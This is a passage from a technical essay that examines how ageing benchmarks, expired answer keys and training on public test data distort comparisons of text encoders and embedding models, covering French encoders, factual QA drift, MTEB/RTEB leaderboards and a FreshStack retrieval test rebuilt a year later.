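| ModernBERT | 2024 corpus | 92.03 ± 0.14 | 81.34 ± 0.35 | 61.47 ± 0.46 | 83.28 ± 0.34 |
| ModernBERT | Filtered corpus | 91.80 ± 0.47 | 81.11 ± 0.26 | 62.07 ± 0.44 | 83.66 ± 0.67 |
| CamemBERTav2 | 2024 corpus | 93.40 ± 0.62 | 83.04 ± 0.19 | 64.29 ± 0.31 | 84.82 ± 0.54 |

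CamemBERTav2, which uses the older DeBERTaV3 design, outperforms a ModernBERT trained on the same text by 1.7 points on FQuAD and 1.5 on XNLI. These gaps are 9 and 5 times the standard error across fine-tuning runs. CamemBERTav2 made only one pass through the corpus, but that pass took about 2,700 GPU hours, twice as many as ModernBERT's entire training, so the study does not control for compute.

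The comparison also does not separate the effects of model design and training objective, because ModernBERT was trained to restore hidden tokens and CamemBERTav2 to detect replaced ones. Park and colleagues compared the two objectives in English encoders of the same size. Detecting replacements had the largest advantage when they changed the usual 15% of the text, and a smaller one when they changed much less or much more. Part of DeBERTaV3's lead may therefore come from its training objective.

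The filtered corpus made little difference to final scores. Antoun and colleagues describe slight gains on question answering, review classification and XNLI, but in their table the filtered version scores lower on FQuAD F1 and reviews. Of six measures on five tests, only exact match on FQuAD differs by at least two standard errors, and one such difference among six is fairly likely by chance. The model did reach its final level sooner with the filtered text. After further training on long documents, the filtered version scored 0.8 points higher on XNLI but 0.8 lower on named-entity recognition.

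### Saturated tests or diminishing returns?

Antoun and colleagues suggest that the filtered corpus had little effect either because encoders gain little from more data beyond some point or because the standard French tests have become too saturated to show the gain. Saturation is plausible for tagging and parsing, but it is a poor explanation for FQuAD, XNLI and named-entity recognition, because those tests clearly separate CamemBERTav2 from ModernBERT. A larger CamemBERT, with 335 million parameters, had already reached 85.7 on XNLI in 2019.

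The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger. Martin and colleagues found in 2019 that training on the 4-gigabyte sample of web text worked about as well as training on all 138 gigabytes, both on XNLI (81.88 and 81.55 on validation data) and in parsing (89.87 and 89.88). Park and colleagues trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, an English reading test, levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, although higher scores were still possible. With 15% of tokens hidden, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 91.8 on GLUE and a 380-million-parameter model scored 90.2. Training the smaller model to imitate the larger one raised its score to 90.8.

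Training text still matters when the starting corpus is small or narrow. In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) changed a BERT-like encoder one step at a time. Replacing Wikipedia and books with a far larger web collection raised its GLUE score by 3.6%, more than any other step, including doubling the model's size. Training text also mattered in French, where CamemBERT's XNLI score dropped to 78.32 with 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia instead of web text. Moving from one large web corpus to another, as with the filtered ModernBERT, is a much smaller change.

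The scores show diminishing returns, but the models may have kept learning things that these tests do not measure. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the models' errors in predicting hidden words kept falling long after the scores had levelled off. Later versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder also kept improving on multiple-choice questions when given five examples and no further training, but they no longer did better after being fine-tuned on such questions. Fine-tuning can apparently even out earlier differences in the representations.

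A new test could show which of the two readings is right without any new pre-training. It would need harder French items for the same tasks, on which a larger encoder clearly beats a small one, to confirm that the test can detect improvement. If the filtered ModernBERT then beats the other ModernBERT, the old tests failed to detect a real gain. If the two still tie while CamemBERTav2 stays ahead, the extra text added little for these tasks. Scoring the vectors with and without fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning removes the difference.

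Measuring the effect of newer language needs a separate experiment, because in all the French comparisons the size, source or filtering of the text changes along with its date. A cleaner experiment could draw equal samples from OSCAR's 2019 and 2023 releases, train the same encoder several times on each, and test both sets of encoders on French news from 2018 and 2024 labelled by the same rules. Training on 4 gigabytes gave results close to those from the full corpus on most tasks, so this need not take much compute. If newer text corrects for drift, the encoders trained on the 2023 sample should do better than the others on the 2024 news but not on the 2018 news. Antoun and colleagues present their results as support for updating models regularly to counter drift, but they acknowledge that many benchmarks no longer reflect current language.

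### GLUE and retrieval scores for English encoders

English encoder papers rely on old tests too. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* acknowledges that GLUE is often considered saturated but uses it because it is still a common benchmark for small encoders. GLUE does separate generations of models. The base-size BERT scores 84.7, DeBERTaV3 88.1 and ModernBERT 88.4. The gap between the last two is too small to show much, particularly as the scores for the earlier models come from other papers. Le Breton and colleagues add that four of GLUE's nine datasets test much the same skill, judging whether one sentence implies another, and that some are small and ambiguously labelled.

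A high GLUE score is also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. On BEIR, a set of 15 retrieval tests in which the model ranks documents for a query, DeBERTaV3 averages 20.2 and the much older BERT 38.9 when each encodes a text as a single vector. When Park and colleagues raised the share of hidden tokens from 6% to 50%, the GLUE score fell from 89.5 to 87.5, while the BEIR score rose from 43.5 to 45.0.

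Even a test with low scores can fail to distinguish older models from newer ones. On Few-NERD, a 2021 test of recognizing names, BERT scores 66.6 and UltraBERT scores 67.4. UltraBERT is the 2026 model that Park and colleagues built from these findings. The gap is much larger on a test of finding relevant code, where BERT scores 6.6 and UltraBERT scores 39.1.

BEIR includes one test on a subject that did not exist in 2018, TREC-COVID, in which models have to find the right scientific articles for queries about the pandemic. ModernBERT scores 72.1 on it and BERT 49.5. This gap accounts for more than half of ModernBERT's 2.7-point lead over BERT in the BEIR average. ModernBERT ranks first among the base-size models, but without TREC-COVID it averages 39.4 and falls behind GTE-en-MLM, another recent encoder, at 40.8.

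Newer training text may explain this result, as *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* suggests, but GTE-en-MLM was also trained on updated text and scores only 49.7 on TREC-COVID, practically the same as BERT. ModernBERT's training text included scientific literature, which could have helped with these articles regardless of their date. TREC-COVID was also one of the four tests that ModernBERT's developers used to choose each model's learning rate.

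## Factual question sets whose answers have expired

An ageing test of factual knowledge can penalise newer training text, as in the earlier example of the British prime minister, whereas the tests in the French comparisons could at worst only fail to reward it. In such a test of knowledge, the tester asks the model a question, usually without supplying any text to read, and compares the model's answer with a fixed answer key.

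*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about the world's most populous country in SelfAware, a question set released in May 2023. The answer key lists China. That answer was probably out of date when the set was released, because Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth of the United Nations Population Division projected that India would overtake China in April 2023. A model that correctly answers India gets no point.

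### How expired answers reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the answers to 50 have changed since its release. An older model learned from text written before the changes, and a newer one from text written after them. On the 950 unchanged questions, the older model gets 665 right and the newer one 684. On the 50 changed questions, the older model gives the old answer 35 times and never the current one. The newer model gives the current answer 35 times and the old one 5 times.

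| Scoring rule | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 70.0% | 68.9% | −1.1 points |
| Updated key | 66.5% | 71.9% | +5.4 points |
| Either answer accepted | 70.0% | 72.4% | +2.4 points |
| Changed questions dropped | 70.0% | 72.0% | +2.0 points |

The newer model knows more about both kinds of question, yet the original key puts it second. Let e be the share of questions with expired answers, and let o and n be the shares of those questions on which the older and newer models give the old answer. The original key reverses the ranking whenever the newer model's lead on the unchanged questions is smaller than

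e × (o − n) / (1 − e).

The break-even lead here is 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.1)/0.95, or 3.2 points. A newer model with a larger lead would still rank first, but the outdated answer key would make its advantage look smaller than it is.

### Five question sets and eight models

To find out how common expired answers are, Jiang and colleagues examined five question sets released between 2017 and 2023. They first used Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a verifiable answer that can change. The model judged each question three times, and they used the majority result. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, it found every time-sensitive one and classified 90% of all the questions correctly. The published figures imply that about one in six of the questions it picked was not time-sensitive.

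Jiang and colleagues then looked up current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. They searched Wikipedia first. If Wikipedia did not cover a question, a program split it into parts and searched Google up to 15 times. Language models extracted an answer from the results and judged whether two answers stated the same fact.

For each time-sensitive question, let k be the answer in the key, c the current answer from the search, and m the answer of the model under test. With N time-sensitive questions in a set, the three measures are:

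Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions with k ≠ c) / N

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number with m = c and m ≠ k) / N

Temporal Alignment Gap = (number with m = c, minus number with m = k) / N.

The drift score describes only the question set. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong. The alignment gap subtracts from this rate the share of questions on which the model gains a point with an outdated answer, so it is positive if the model agrees with the search results more often than with the key. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, matched the current answer on 36.97% of the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions and the key on 23.93%, a gap of 13.04 points.

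| Question set | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Reported drift | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 22.10% |

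Reported drift ranges from 24.19% on Natural Questions to 63.78% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Across the eight models, misleading rates range from 7.56% to GPT-4o-mini's 24.06% on Natural Questions. The alignment gap is positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

### Two drift scores that conflict with the models' results

The highest and lowest drift scores are both probably wrong. BoolQ answers are either yes or no, so when the key and the current answer differ, a model's answer must match exactly one of them. The drift score should therefore equal the share of questions on which a model matches only the current answer plus the share on which it matches only the key. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.78% of the questions and the key on 73.33%. It matched only the current answer on 17.11%, so it matched both on 60.67% and only the key on 12.66%.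 Adding 17.11% and 12.66% gives a drift of about 30%. The same calculation gives between 26% and 30% for each of the eight models, less than half the reported 63.78%.

Natural Questions has open answers, so a model's answer can match neither the key nor the search result, and the same sum gives only a minimum for the drift score. For GPT-4o-mini that minimum is 24.06 + 11.02, or about 35%, well above the reported 24.19%. Both reported drift scores are identical to the shares of Qwen2.5-14B's answers that Jiang and colleagues list as current for the same question sets, so the cause is probably a copying error. The drift scores for the other three sets agree with the models' results to within about a point.

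In the published figures, older sets have not always drifted more: TriviaQA, from 2017, has drifted less than BoolQ, from 2019. Correcting BoolQ's figure to about 28% removes that exception, but TruthfulQA has still drifted as much as TriviaQA despite being five years younger.

A dataset's release date is a poor guide to the age of its answers. SelfAware takes questions from older sets, including TriviaQA. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists a TriviaQA question about the current Attorney General for England and Wales, with Dominic Grieve as the answer. Grieve left office in 2014, three years before TriviaQA came out.

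### Errors in the current answers

Human reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers to be accurate. A wrong search result usually differs from the answer key, so a question set whose answers had not changed could still show drift of around 10%. Errors can also hide drift, because the instructions allowed a search to end with evidence that was not the most recent available, and counted evidence as too old only if it was more than ten years out of date.

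The answer key can also be wrong for reasons other than age, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes of TruthfulQA. In a reply to peer reviewers, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The answer in the key is yes, while the search found that viewers can watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. But the accompanying passage already describes the paid version as an extra service without adverts, so the original answer was probably a mistake, yet the mismatch counts as drift.

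Another problem is that two of the tested models helped produce the current answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted them from Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-14B from the Google results. These two also have the highest average misleading rates, 21.3% and 17.0%. If either model filled gaps in the evidence from memory, its test answers would tend to match the ones it had extracted. The two models may also have more knowledge than the other six. Extracting the answers with an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

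The results of Jiang and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that newer models are more vulnerable to outdated answer keys. Llama 3.1 8B came out in the same month as GPT-4o-mini, but its misleading rate on Natural Questions is 11.40%, less than half of GPT-4o-mini's. Averaged over the five sets, the rate is 12.1% for Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and 11.0% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. A model can lose a point for a current answer only if it knows that answer, so the rate depends on how much the model knows as well as on how recent its training text is.

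On BoolQ, even guessing produces a high misleading rate. With a drift of 28%, random yes-or-no answers would match the current answer but not the dataset's on about 14% of the time-sensitive questions. The eight models' rates range from 7.6% to 17.1%, which is weak evidence that they know the current facts.

BoolQ was also designed as a reading test, with a passage for each question, but these figures come from a version without the passages. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from 4.4 to −14.9 points, and the gap also fell for six of the other seven models. They conclude that outdated passages make models favour old facts. That is a danger for a system meant to give current information, but in a reading test an answer that follows the passage is correct even if the facts have since changed.

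### The effect on the whole score

Drift scores and misleading rates apply only to the time-sensitive questions, which are a minority in each set. One peer reviewer multiplied the drift score by the time-sensitive share and found that, in three of the five sets, less than 3.2% of the answers had expired. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the bias, because the bias arises only within the time-sensitive subset. Their measures describe the bias within that subset, but someone comparing two published scores needs to know its effect on the whole test.

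That effect is a model's misleading rate or alignment gap multiplied by the time-sensitive share. The table gives it for GPT-4o-mini, using the corrected drift for BoolQ and Natural Questions. The last two columns show what would change if the search results replaced the answer key.

| Question set | Expired answers, share of whole set | Points lost for current answers | Net change in score | Change in lead over Llama 3.1 8B |
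|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| BoolQ | about 4% | 2.4 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Natural Questions | at least 3.6% | 2.5 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.2% | 4.5 | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| SelfAware | 3.2% | 2.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

Expired answers have little effect on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, they reduce GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama by 3.5 points, or 29 questions. With 817 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of a gap is about 2.5 points if the scores are treated as independent, so this effect could determine which of two similar models ranks higher. On BoolQ, the net change for GPT-4o-mini is small, but Llama's score would fall by 1.7 points if the current answers were used as the key. The effect on a comparison can be much larger than the effect on either score.

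These estimates depend on how many questions are time-sensitive, and other researchers have found more of them. Pletenev and colleagues ran a classifier on samples of 500 questions from each of several sets, and it labelled 18% of the Natural Questions sample and 6% of the TriviaQA sample as changeable. The classifier mistakes permanent facts for changeable ones about twice as often as the reverse, so these shares may be too high. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) used human annotators to estimate that 16.5% of the questions in an open-domain version of Natural Questions have answers that depend on when or where the question is asked. If the true share is closer to 17% than 10%, the effect on the whole score could be up to two-thirds larger.

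The eight models are also small by current standards and date from July 2023 to September 2024. Larger models can recall more facts, and models that search the web should give current answers more often, so an outdated key could mark more of their correct answers wrong. This loss cannot exceed the expired share of the whole set. On TruthfulQA, a model that gave the current correct answer to every question would score about 93%, and this ceiling falls as more answers expire. A model that had memorised the key could score higher. Its outdated answers would look the same as those of a model trained on old text, so such contamination can hide the effect of expired answers.

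### Repairing the answer key

One fix is to add a date to each question. The most populous country as of 2020, for example, will always be China. Zhang and Choi tested this by appending "as of" and a year to questions for a system that looks up passages in Wikipedia. On 400 questions whose answers do not depend on the date, its accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. Fine-tuning on dated questions raised it to 39.8%. Current language models probably handle such wording better, but adding a date can change scores even when it should make no difference, so testers would have to rerun every model on the dated questions.

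Adding a date also changes what the question measures, because a newer model now has to give the answer that was correct on that date. Zhang and Choi's system gave the current answer to 19.5% of questions but the previous one to only 6.2%. For a fair comparison, the date should fall within the period that both models' training text covers.

The answer key can be updated without changing the questions. Jiang and colleagues report that looking up answers for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each. But retrieval accuracy was 89.5%, so an automatic update would put about 80 wrong answers into the key. People would need to check at least the answers that changed.

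Testers who have saved the models' answers can rescore them without running the models again. Jiang and colleagues give a shortcut for when only totals are available. Multiplying the alignment gap by the time-sensitive share and adding the result to the original score gives the score under the updated key. Using the misleading rate in place of the alignment gap gives the score with either answer accepted. Accepting either answer never lowers a score, but it still rewards outdated knowledge.

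Updating the answer key lowers an older model's score even though the model has not changed, because the test then partly measures how recent the model's training text is. Zhang and Choi tested a model trained on text up to February 2019 against answers from February 2021. It got 28.8% of the questions right when the answer had stayed the same since 2018, but only 5.3% when it had changed. Scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the key, so each score needs the key's date beside it. New answers also expire. In 2025, Pletenev and colleagues changed the answer for the host of the next Winter Olympics from Beijing to Milan, which has been wrong since the Games there ended in February 2026.

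Pletenev and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose answers can change. This loses little precision, since removing a fifth of TruthfulQA would raise the standard error by only about 12%. Scores on the remaining questions stay comparable over the years, and testers can recompute old scores from saved answers. Deciding which questions to drop is harder. Their classifier treated the area of Liechtenstein as changeable but the number of works by Stephen King, who is still writing, as permanent.

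Dropping these questions also removes the ones on which newer training text should help most. In the invented example, dropping them puts the models back in the right order but shrinks the newer model's lead from 5.4 points to 2.0. Continually renewed question sets, such as those that *YourBench* (2025) generates from recent documents, test current facts but lack the fixed questions that make old scores comparable.

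When comparing an older representation with a newer one, it is better to keep both kinds of question and score them separately with a dated answer key, much as Zhang and Choi did. In the invented example, the newer model would lead by 2 points on unchanged facts and by 70 on changed ones. A reader could then see how much of the newer model's advantage comes from newer information, and weight the two results by how often users ask about facts that change.

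## Text-embedding leaderboards and a retrieval test rebuilt a year later

Outdated answers distort a test less when the task is to find a document rather than recall a fact. If a test's documents date from 2018, the passage naming that year's officeholder is still the correct result, and training on newer text that names the successor doesn't lower a model's score. Search tasks like this make up a large part of the leaderboards developers use to compare text embeddings. The main threat to those comparisons is that developers train on the same public data that the leaderboards use.

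A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, such as a query, a sentence or a document. A search system computes the vectors of all its documents in advance and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The usual score is nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the top ten adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, where i is its position, and the score is that total divided by the highest total possible. If a query has only one relevant document, the score is 1 if that document is first, 0.63 if it is second, 0.29 if it is tenth, and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

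The best-known leaderboard is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which started in 2022. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) counts 56 datasets in MTEB's English version, covering classification, clustering, similarity ratings and retrieval. The retrieval tests are those of BEIR, the 2021 collection on which ModernBERT beat BERT. *MMTEB* (2025) expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

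### Old texts on a newer leaderboard

Many of the datasets are much older than the leaderboard. 20 Newsgroups, a set of internet forum posts to sort by topic, dates from 1995. The similarity ratings in STS12 date from 2012, the Bing search questions in MS MARCO from 2016, Natural Questions from 2019, and Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, from 2020. The leaderboard's original English version contains nothing later than 2022, so its scores cannot reflect how well a model handles words coined since then.

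BEIR also reuses earlier datasets, some of which were built for tasks other than retrieval. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) argues that fact verification and citation prediction are not really search, so scores on them are a poor measure of how well a model searches.

Some of the old sets have also lost most of their ability to separate good models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares scores on original test texts with scores on transformed versions. On Banking77, four recent models score between 90.9 and 92.4 on the original texts but between 79.6 and 87.6 on the transformed ones, and the model ranked last on the originals moves up to second. Transforming a text can damage its meaning, which would lower every score but would not by itself make the spread five times as wide. The models may have learned the original wording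 too well, or some may cope better with unusual phrasing.

### Training on the benchmark's own data

MTEB is meant to measure zero-shot performance, which is how well a model does on tasks it was not trained for. But many of its datasets have a public training portion as well as a test portion. A model trained on the public portion learns from questions that come from the same source as the test and are labelled by the same rules. Its score then no longer shows how it would do on a new task, even if the test items remain unseen and there is no contamination in the strict sense. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest-ranking models on the original English version got there by training on benchmark tasks, and that models with lower scores might do better on unfamiliar data.

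*mDenseOn with the mLateOn* discloses the training data for two English retrieval models, DenseOn and LateOn, in the release notes for their multilingual successors. The English models' fine-tuning data came from seven datasets, five of which (MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and FiQA) are also in BEIR.

A modest benefit from such training would be enough to reorder the leaderboard. In the release notes, seven models that use one vector per text have BEIR averages between 55.04 and 56.70. If training on a dataset's own training portion raised a model's score on that dataset by 5 points, doing this for five of BEIR's 15 datasets would raise its average by 5 × 5/15, or 1.67 points, which would move the lowest of the seven to the top.

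To check for actual overlap, the developers removed BEIR examples that matched their own training data exactly or shared at least half of their 13-word sequences with it. LateOn, a late-interaction model, stayed in first place. Such models keep a separate vector for each token and compare queries with documents token by token. All the late-interaction models held their rank or rose, one by six places, while nearly all the single-vector models fell. Scores on the original BEIR may therefore have overstated how well single-vector models perform. But a model also falls in rank when others improve, and removing examples changed the difficulty of the tests. The check also cannot detect overlap with the other models' training data, which is largely unknown.

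A model can fit a benchmark even when its training data doesn't overlap with it. In *DenseOn unsupervised*, the developers acknowledge that they chose their training data mixture mostly by its BEIR results. Faruqui and colleagues described the same problem for word similarity sets.

BEIR scores also depend on much more than the underlying encoder. The release notes compare two embedding models that both start from ModernBERT but were trained for retrieval on different data. Their BEIR averages differ by almost 2.5 points, which is close to the 2.7-point lead ModernBERT had over BERT when both had the same retrieval training. A reader who compares an old and a new encoder by their leaderboard scores could easily mistake better retrieval data for a better encoder.

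### What the maintainers changed

Chung and colleagues now ask developers which datasets they trained on, and they publish a zero-shot score for each model:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training / all benchmark datasets).

E5-Mistral, an embedding model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, scores 95% on the newer English version, the score a model would get if it had trained on two of the 41 datasets. The measure is coarse. A model trained on five of the original 56 datasets would score 91%, even if all five were retrieval tests and made up a third of that category. A dataset also counts the same whether the developer used a few examples or all of them, and the score depends on developers answering truthfully.

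At first the maintainers showed only models that had a zero-shot score of 100% or had not disclosed their training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data, while models whose developers disclosed nothing stayed on the list. The maintainers dropped the filter and now display the score beside the results.

The leaderboard's tests also changed. The MTEB (English, v2) benchmark has 41 datasets in seven categories, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark's retrieval part leaves out MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers often fine-tune on them. A contributor, AlexeyVatolin (2025), made cleaned versions of classification datasets by removing duplicates and test items that also appeared in the training portion.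 In the uncleaned versions, training on the permitted portion could expose a model to test items.

MTEB v2, which MTEB (2025) announced in October 2025, is a rewrite of the testing software, not a new set of test questions as the name might suggest. Software changes can still affect scores. Some models expect a short label such as "query:" before each text, and the BGE family scored much too low until the maintainers added support for these labels. The maintainers also replaced developers' self-reported scores with a central collection of reviewed results. A comparison between an older and a newer model should use scores from the same version of the datasets, with each model given the input format it expects.

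In *HAKARI-Bench*, Tateno (2026) cut existing retrieval datasets down to small samples and found that they ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973 for BEIR and 0.983 for the retrieval part of MTEB v2. This shows that the rankings are reproducible, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the samples come from the same public data and a model trained on that data would benefit in both versions.

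### RTEB's private datasets

The maintainers' strongest measure against training on the test was to keep part of it secret. RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, combines open datasets with private ones in fields such as law, finance, medicine and programming. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* reports that only MTEB's maintainers have access to the private data and that they publish just summary statistics and a few examples. Each dataset has at least 1,000 documents and 50 queries, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB*. Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests, so they must trust the maintainers' results. To test a model that runs only on its maker's servers, the maintainers must send the private texts to that company.

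The leaderboard no longer displays the private results. A note on the page, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, describes the removal of the private column as temporary and links to an announcement, but the note itself gives no reason. The change in the leaderboard's code went further than hiding a column. MTEB ranks models by Borda count, which gives a model points for each rival it beats on each task, and this count now includes only the public tasks. The displayed average is also that of the public tasks. For now, then, the RTEB ranking is open to the same objection as MTEB's, since developers can train on everything that determines it. (The next section covers whether private tests saturate more slowly.)

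### Static vectors on retrieval tests

While the private column was still in use, one of the maintainers ran four static models on RTEB, and stephantul published the results in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*. These models are newer than GloVe and their developers trained them to embed whole texts, but each token still has one fixed vector, and a text's embedding is the average of its tokens' vectors. The two "potion" models learned to imitate a larger embedding model, while the other two learned directly from large sets of paired texts.

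| Model | MTEB average | RTEB public | RTEB private |
|---|---|---|---|
| potion-multilingual-128m | 47.23 | 23.23 | 36.63 |
| static-similarity-mrl-multilingual-v1 | 47.24 | 24.54 | 43.73 |
| potion-base-8m (English) | 53.3 | 24.11 | 37.45 |
| static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1 (English) | 51.25 | 29.09 | 44.48 |

The two multilingual models tie on MTEB and differ by only 1.3 points on RTEB's public data, but by 7.1 points on its private data. The private data therefore separates the models where the public data barely does, but contamination need not be the cause. MTEB covers many tasks besides retrieval, and the private datasets may suit one model better. All four models score 13 to 19 points higher on the private data than on the public data, so the two parts differ in difficulty, and a gap between a model's public and private scores can't by itself show whether the model was trained on the test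 data.

No contextual encoder appears in these results. For comparison, Wizwand's *Text Embedding on RTEB (beta)* lists an average of 54.93 for an embedding model based on Qwen3-0.6B and 63.15 for one based on Qwen3-4B. These averages are about 26 and 34 points above the best public score in the table, but the comparison is only rough because the lists of tasks may differ.

The gap is smaller in a direct comparison on another set of retrieval tasks. Minish, which makes the potion models, reports scores of 42.92 for the small Transformer encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 35.06 for its own best static model, and 34.95 for static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1. The static models trail even this small encoder by about 8 points, but they are faster. Hugging Face's *Train 400x faster Static Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2025) reports that they run 100 to 400 times as fast as leading embedding models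 on an ordinary processor.

The gap depends on the task, however. *StaRSE* (2026) presents a static model for Russian that still trails contextual models substantially on retrieval-heavy tasks. But on a retrieval test with long Russian documents, it scores 51.66, within 0.03 points of the contextual encoder USER2-small and 17 points above the next static model.

### The same questions on documents from 2024 and 2025

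An old retrieval test can become outdated when the files it treats as relevant no longer exist. *FreshStack*, one of RTEB's open tests, can be used to measure this effect. Thakur, Lin and colleagues built it from programming questions on the website Stack Overflow and documents from GitHub, where developers publish code and its documentation. The language model GPT-4o splits each accepted answer into key facts and then checks which documents support each fact. A document is relevant if it supports at least one of them.

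In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) repeated this procedure for 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They collected snapshots of the same ten GitHub repositories from October 2024 and October 2025 and split the files into passages of up to 2,048 tokens. For each date, they pooled the top search results from four systems and had a different language model, Command A, judge them.

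LangChain's own repository shrank from 11,037 passages to 3,628 during that year, and its share of the relevant passages fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. Much of the information was by then available elsewhere. For a question about an import error in a PDF loader, 12 passages were relevant in 2024, nearly all of them from LangChain. In 2025, 26 were relevant, from six repositories, with the largest share from LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit. Of the 640 key facts, only one had no supporting passage in the 2025 documents.

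Kuissi and colleagues then ran 14 retrieval systems on both collections and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, and if s pairs change order,

τ = 1 − 2s/91.

| Measure | What it counts | Kendall's τ | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Share of relevant passages in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Relevance and variety in the top 10 | 0.846 | 7 |
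| Coverage@20 | Share of key facts supported in the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

For Recall@50, only Stella 1.5B and Qwen3 0.6B changed places, and they were 0.012 apart in 2024 and 0.001 in 2025. Kuissi and colleagues take the lower correlation for Coverage@20 as a sign that systems struggle to find the varied passages needed to cover every fact. Noise is a simpler explanation. A question has about three key facts on average, so finding or missing one changes its coverage by about a third. Recall depends on many more passages per question, so it should vary less.

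The standard error of a coverage score near 0.8 on 203 questions is at most √(0.8 × 0.2/203), or 0.028. In the largest reversal, Qwen3 0.6B led BGE by 0.027 in 2024 and trailed it by 0.046 in 2025. Even the 2025 gap is only a little over one standard error of the difference, using this upper limit for each score and treating the scores as independent. Scores for each question would show whether any of the 14 swaps reflects a real change.

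A stable ranking can hide changes in the distances between systems:

| System | Recall@50, 2024 | Recall@50, 2025 | Coverage@20, 2024 | Coverage@20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.436 | 0.437 | 0.868 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.362 | 0.372 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| BGE (Gemma-2) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.794 | 0.828 |
| GTE large v1.5 | 0.239 | 0.242 | 0.709 | 0.683 |
| BM25 | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.576 | 0.489 |

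BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and uses no learned vectors. It came last on every measure in both years, so its 13 pairs with the other systems kept their order, which raised the correlations. Without BM25, τ for Coverage@20 would be about 0.64. BM25's coverage fell by 0.087, more than any other system's, and Qwen3 4B's lead over it grew from 0.292 to 0.384. The order of these two systems on the 2024 documents was right, but the gap was smaller than it would be a year later. The gap in Recall@50 between Qwen3 4B and GTE large, by contrast, hardly changed.

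### Fresh judgments on unchanged questions

These results support the claim that a ranking of retrieval systems can stay stable through large changes in the documents if someone judges relevance again. They do not show that the old list of relevant documents would still work. Kuissi and colleagues identify each passage by its file and exact position, so even a small edit near the top of a file can change the identifiers of the passages below it. Scoring the 2025 search results with the 2024 judgments would show how much of the stability depends on the new judgments, but Kuissi and colleagues do not report such a test.

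New judgments can also change a ranking. ZeroEntropy, a company that sells embedding models, had three language models regrade 28 of MTEB's retrieval datasets on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of as relevant or not. The ranking changed noticeably, and the company's own model was among those that rose. ZeroEntropy has an obvious interest in that result, but it also changed the definition of relevance, which Kuissi and colleagues kept constant.

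Other things that stayed the same in the FreshStack comparison probably raised the correlations. Command A judged both collections, so any preference it has for a certain kind of passage would affect both rankings in the same way. Four of the 14 ranked systems (BM25, BGE, E5-Mistral and Qwen3 4B) also helped select the passages to be judged. A relevant passage that the selection missed counts as irrelevant, which may favour those four in both years. The selection used the known answers and key facts as search queries, which the systems did not have when they were ranked. This should reduce the advantage but may not remove it.

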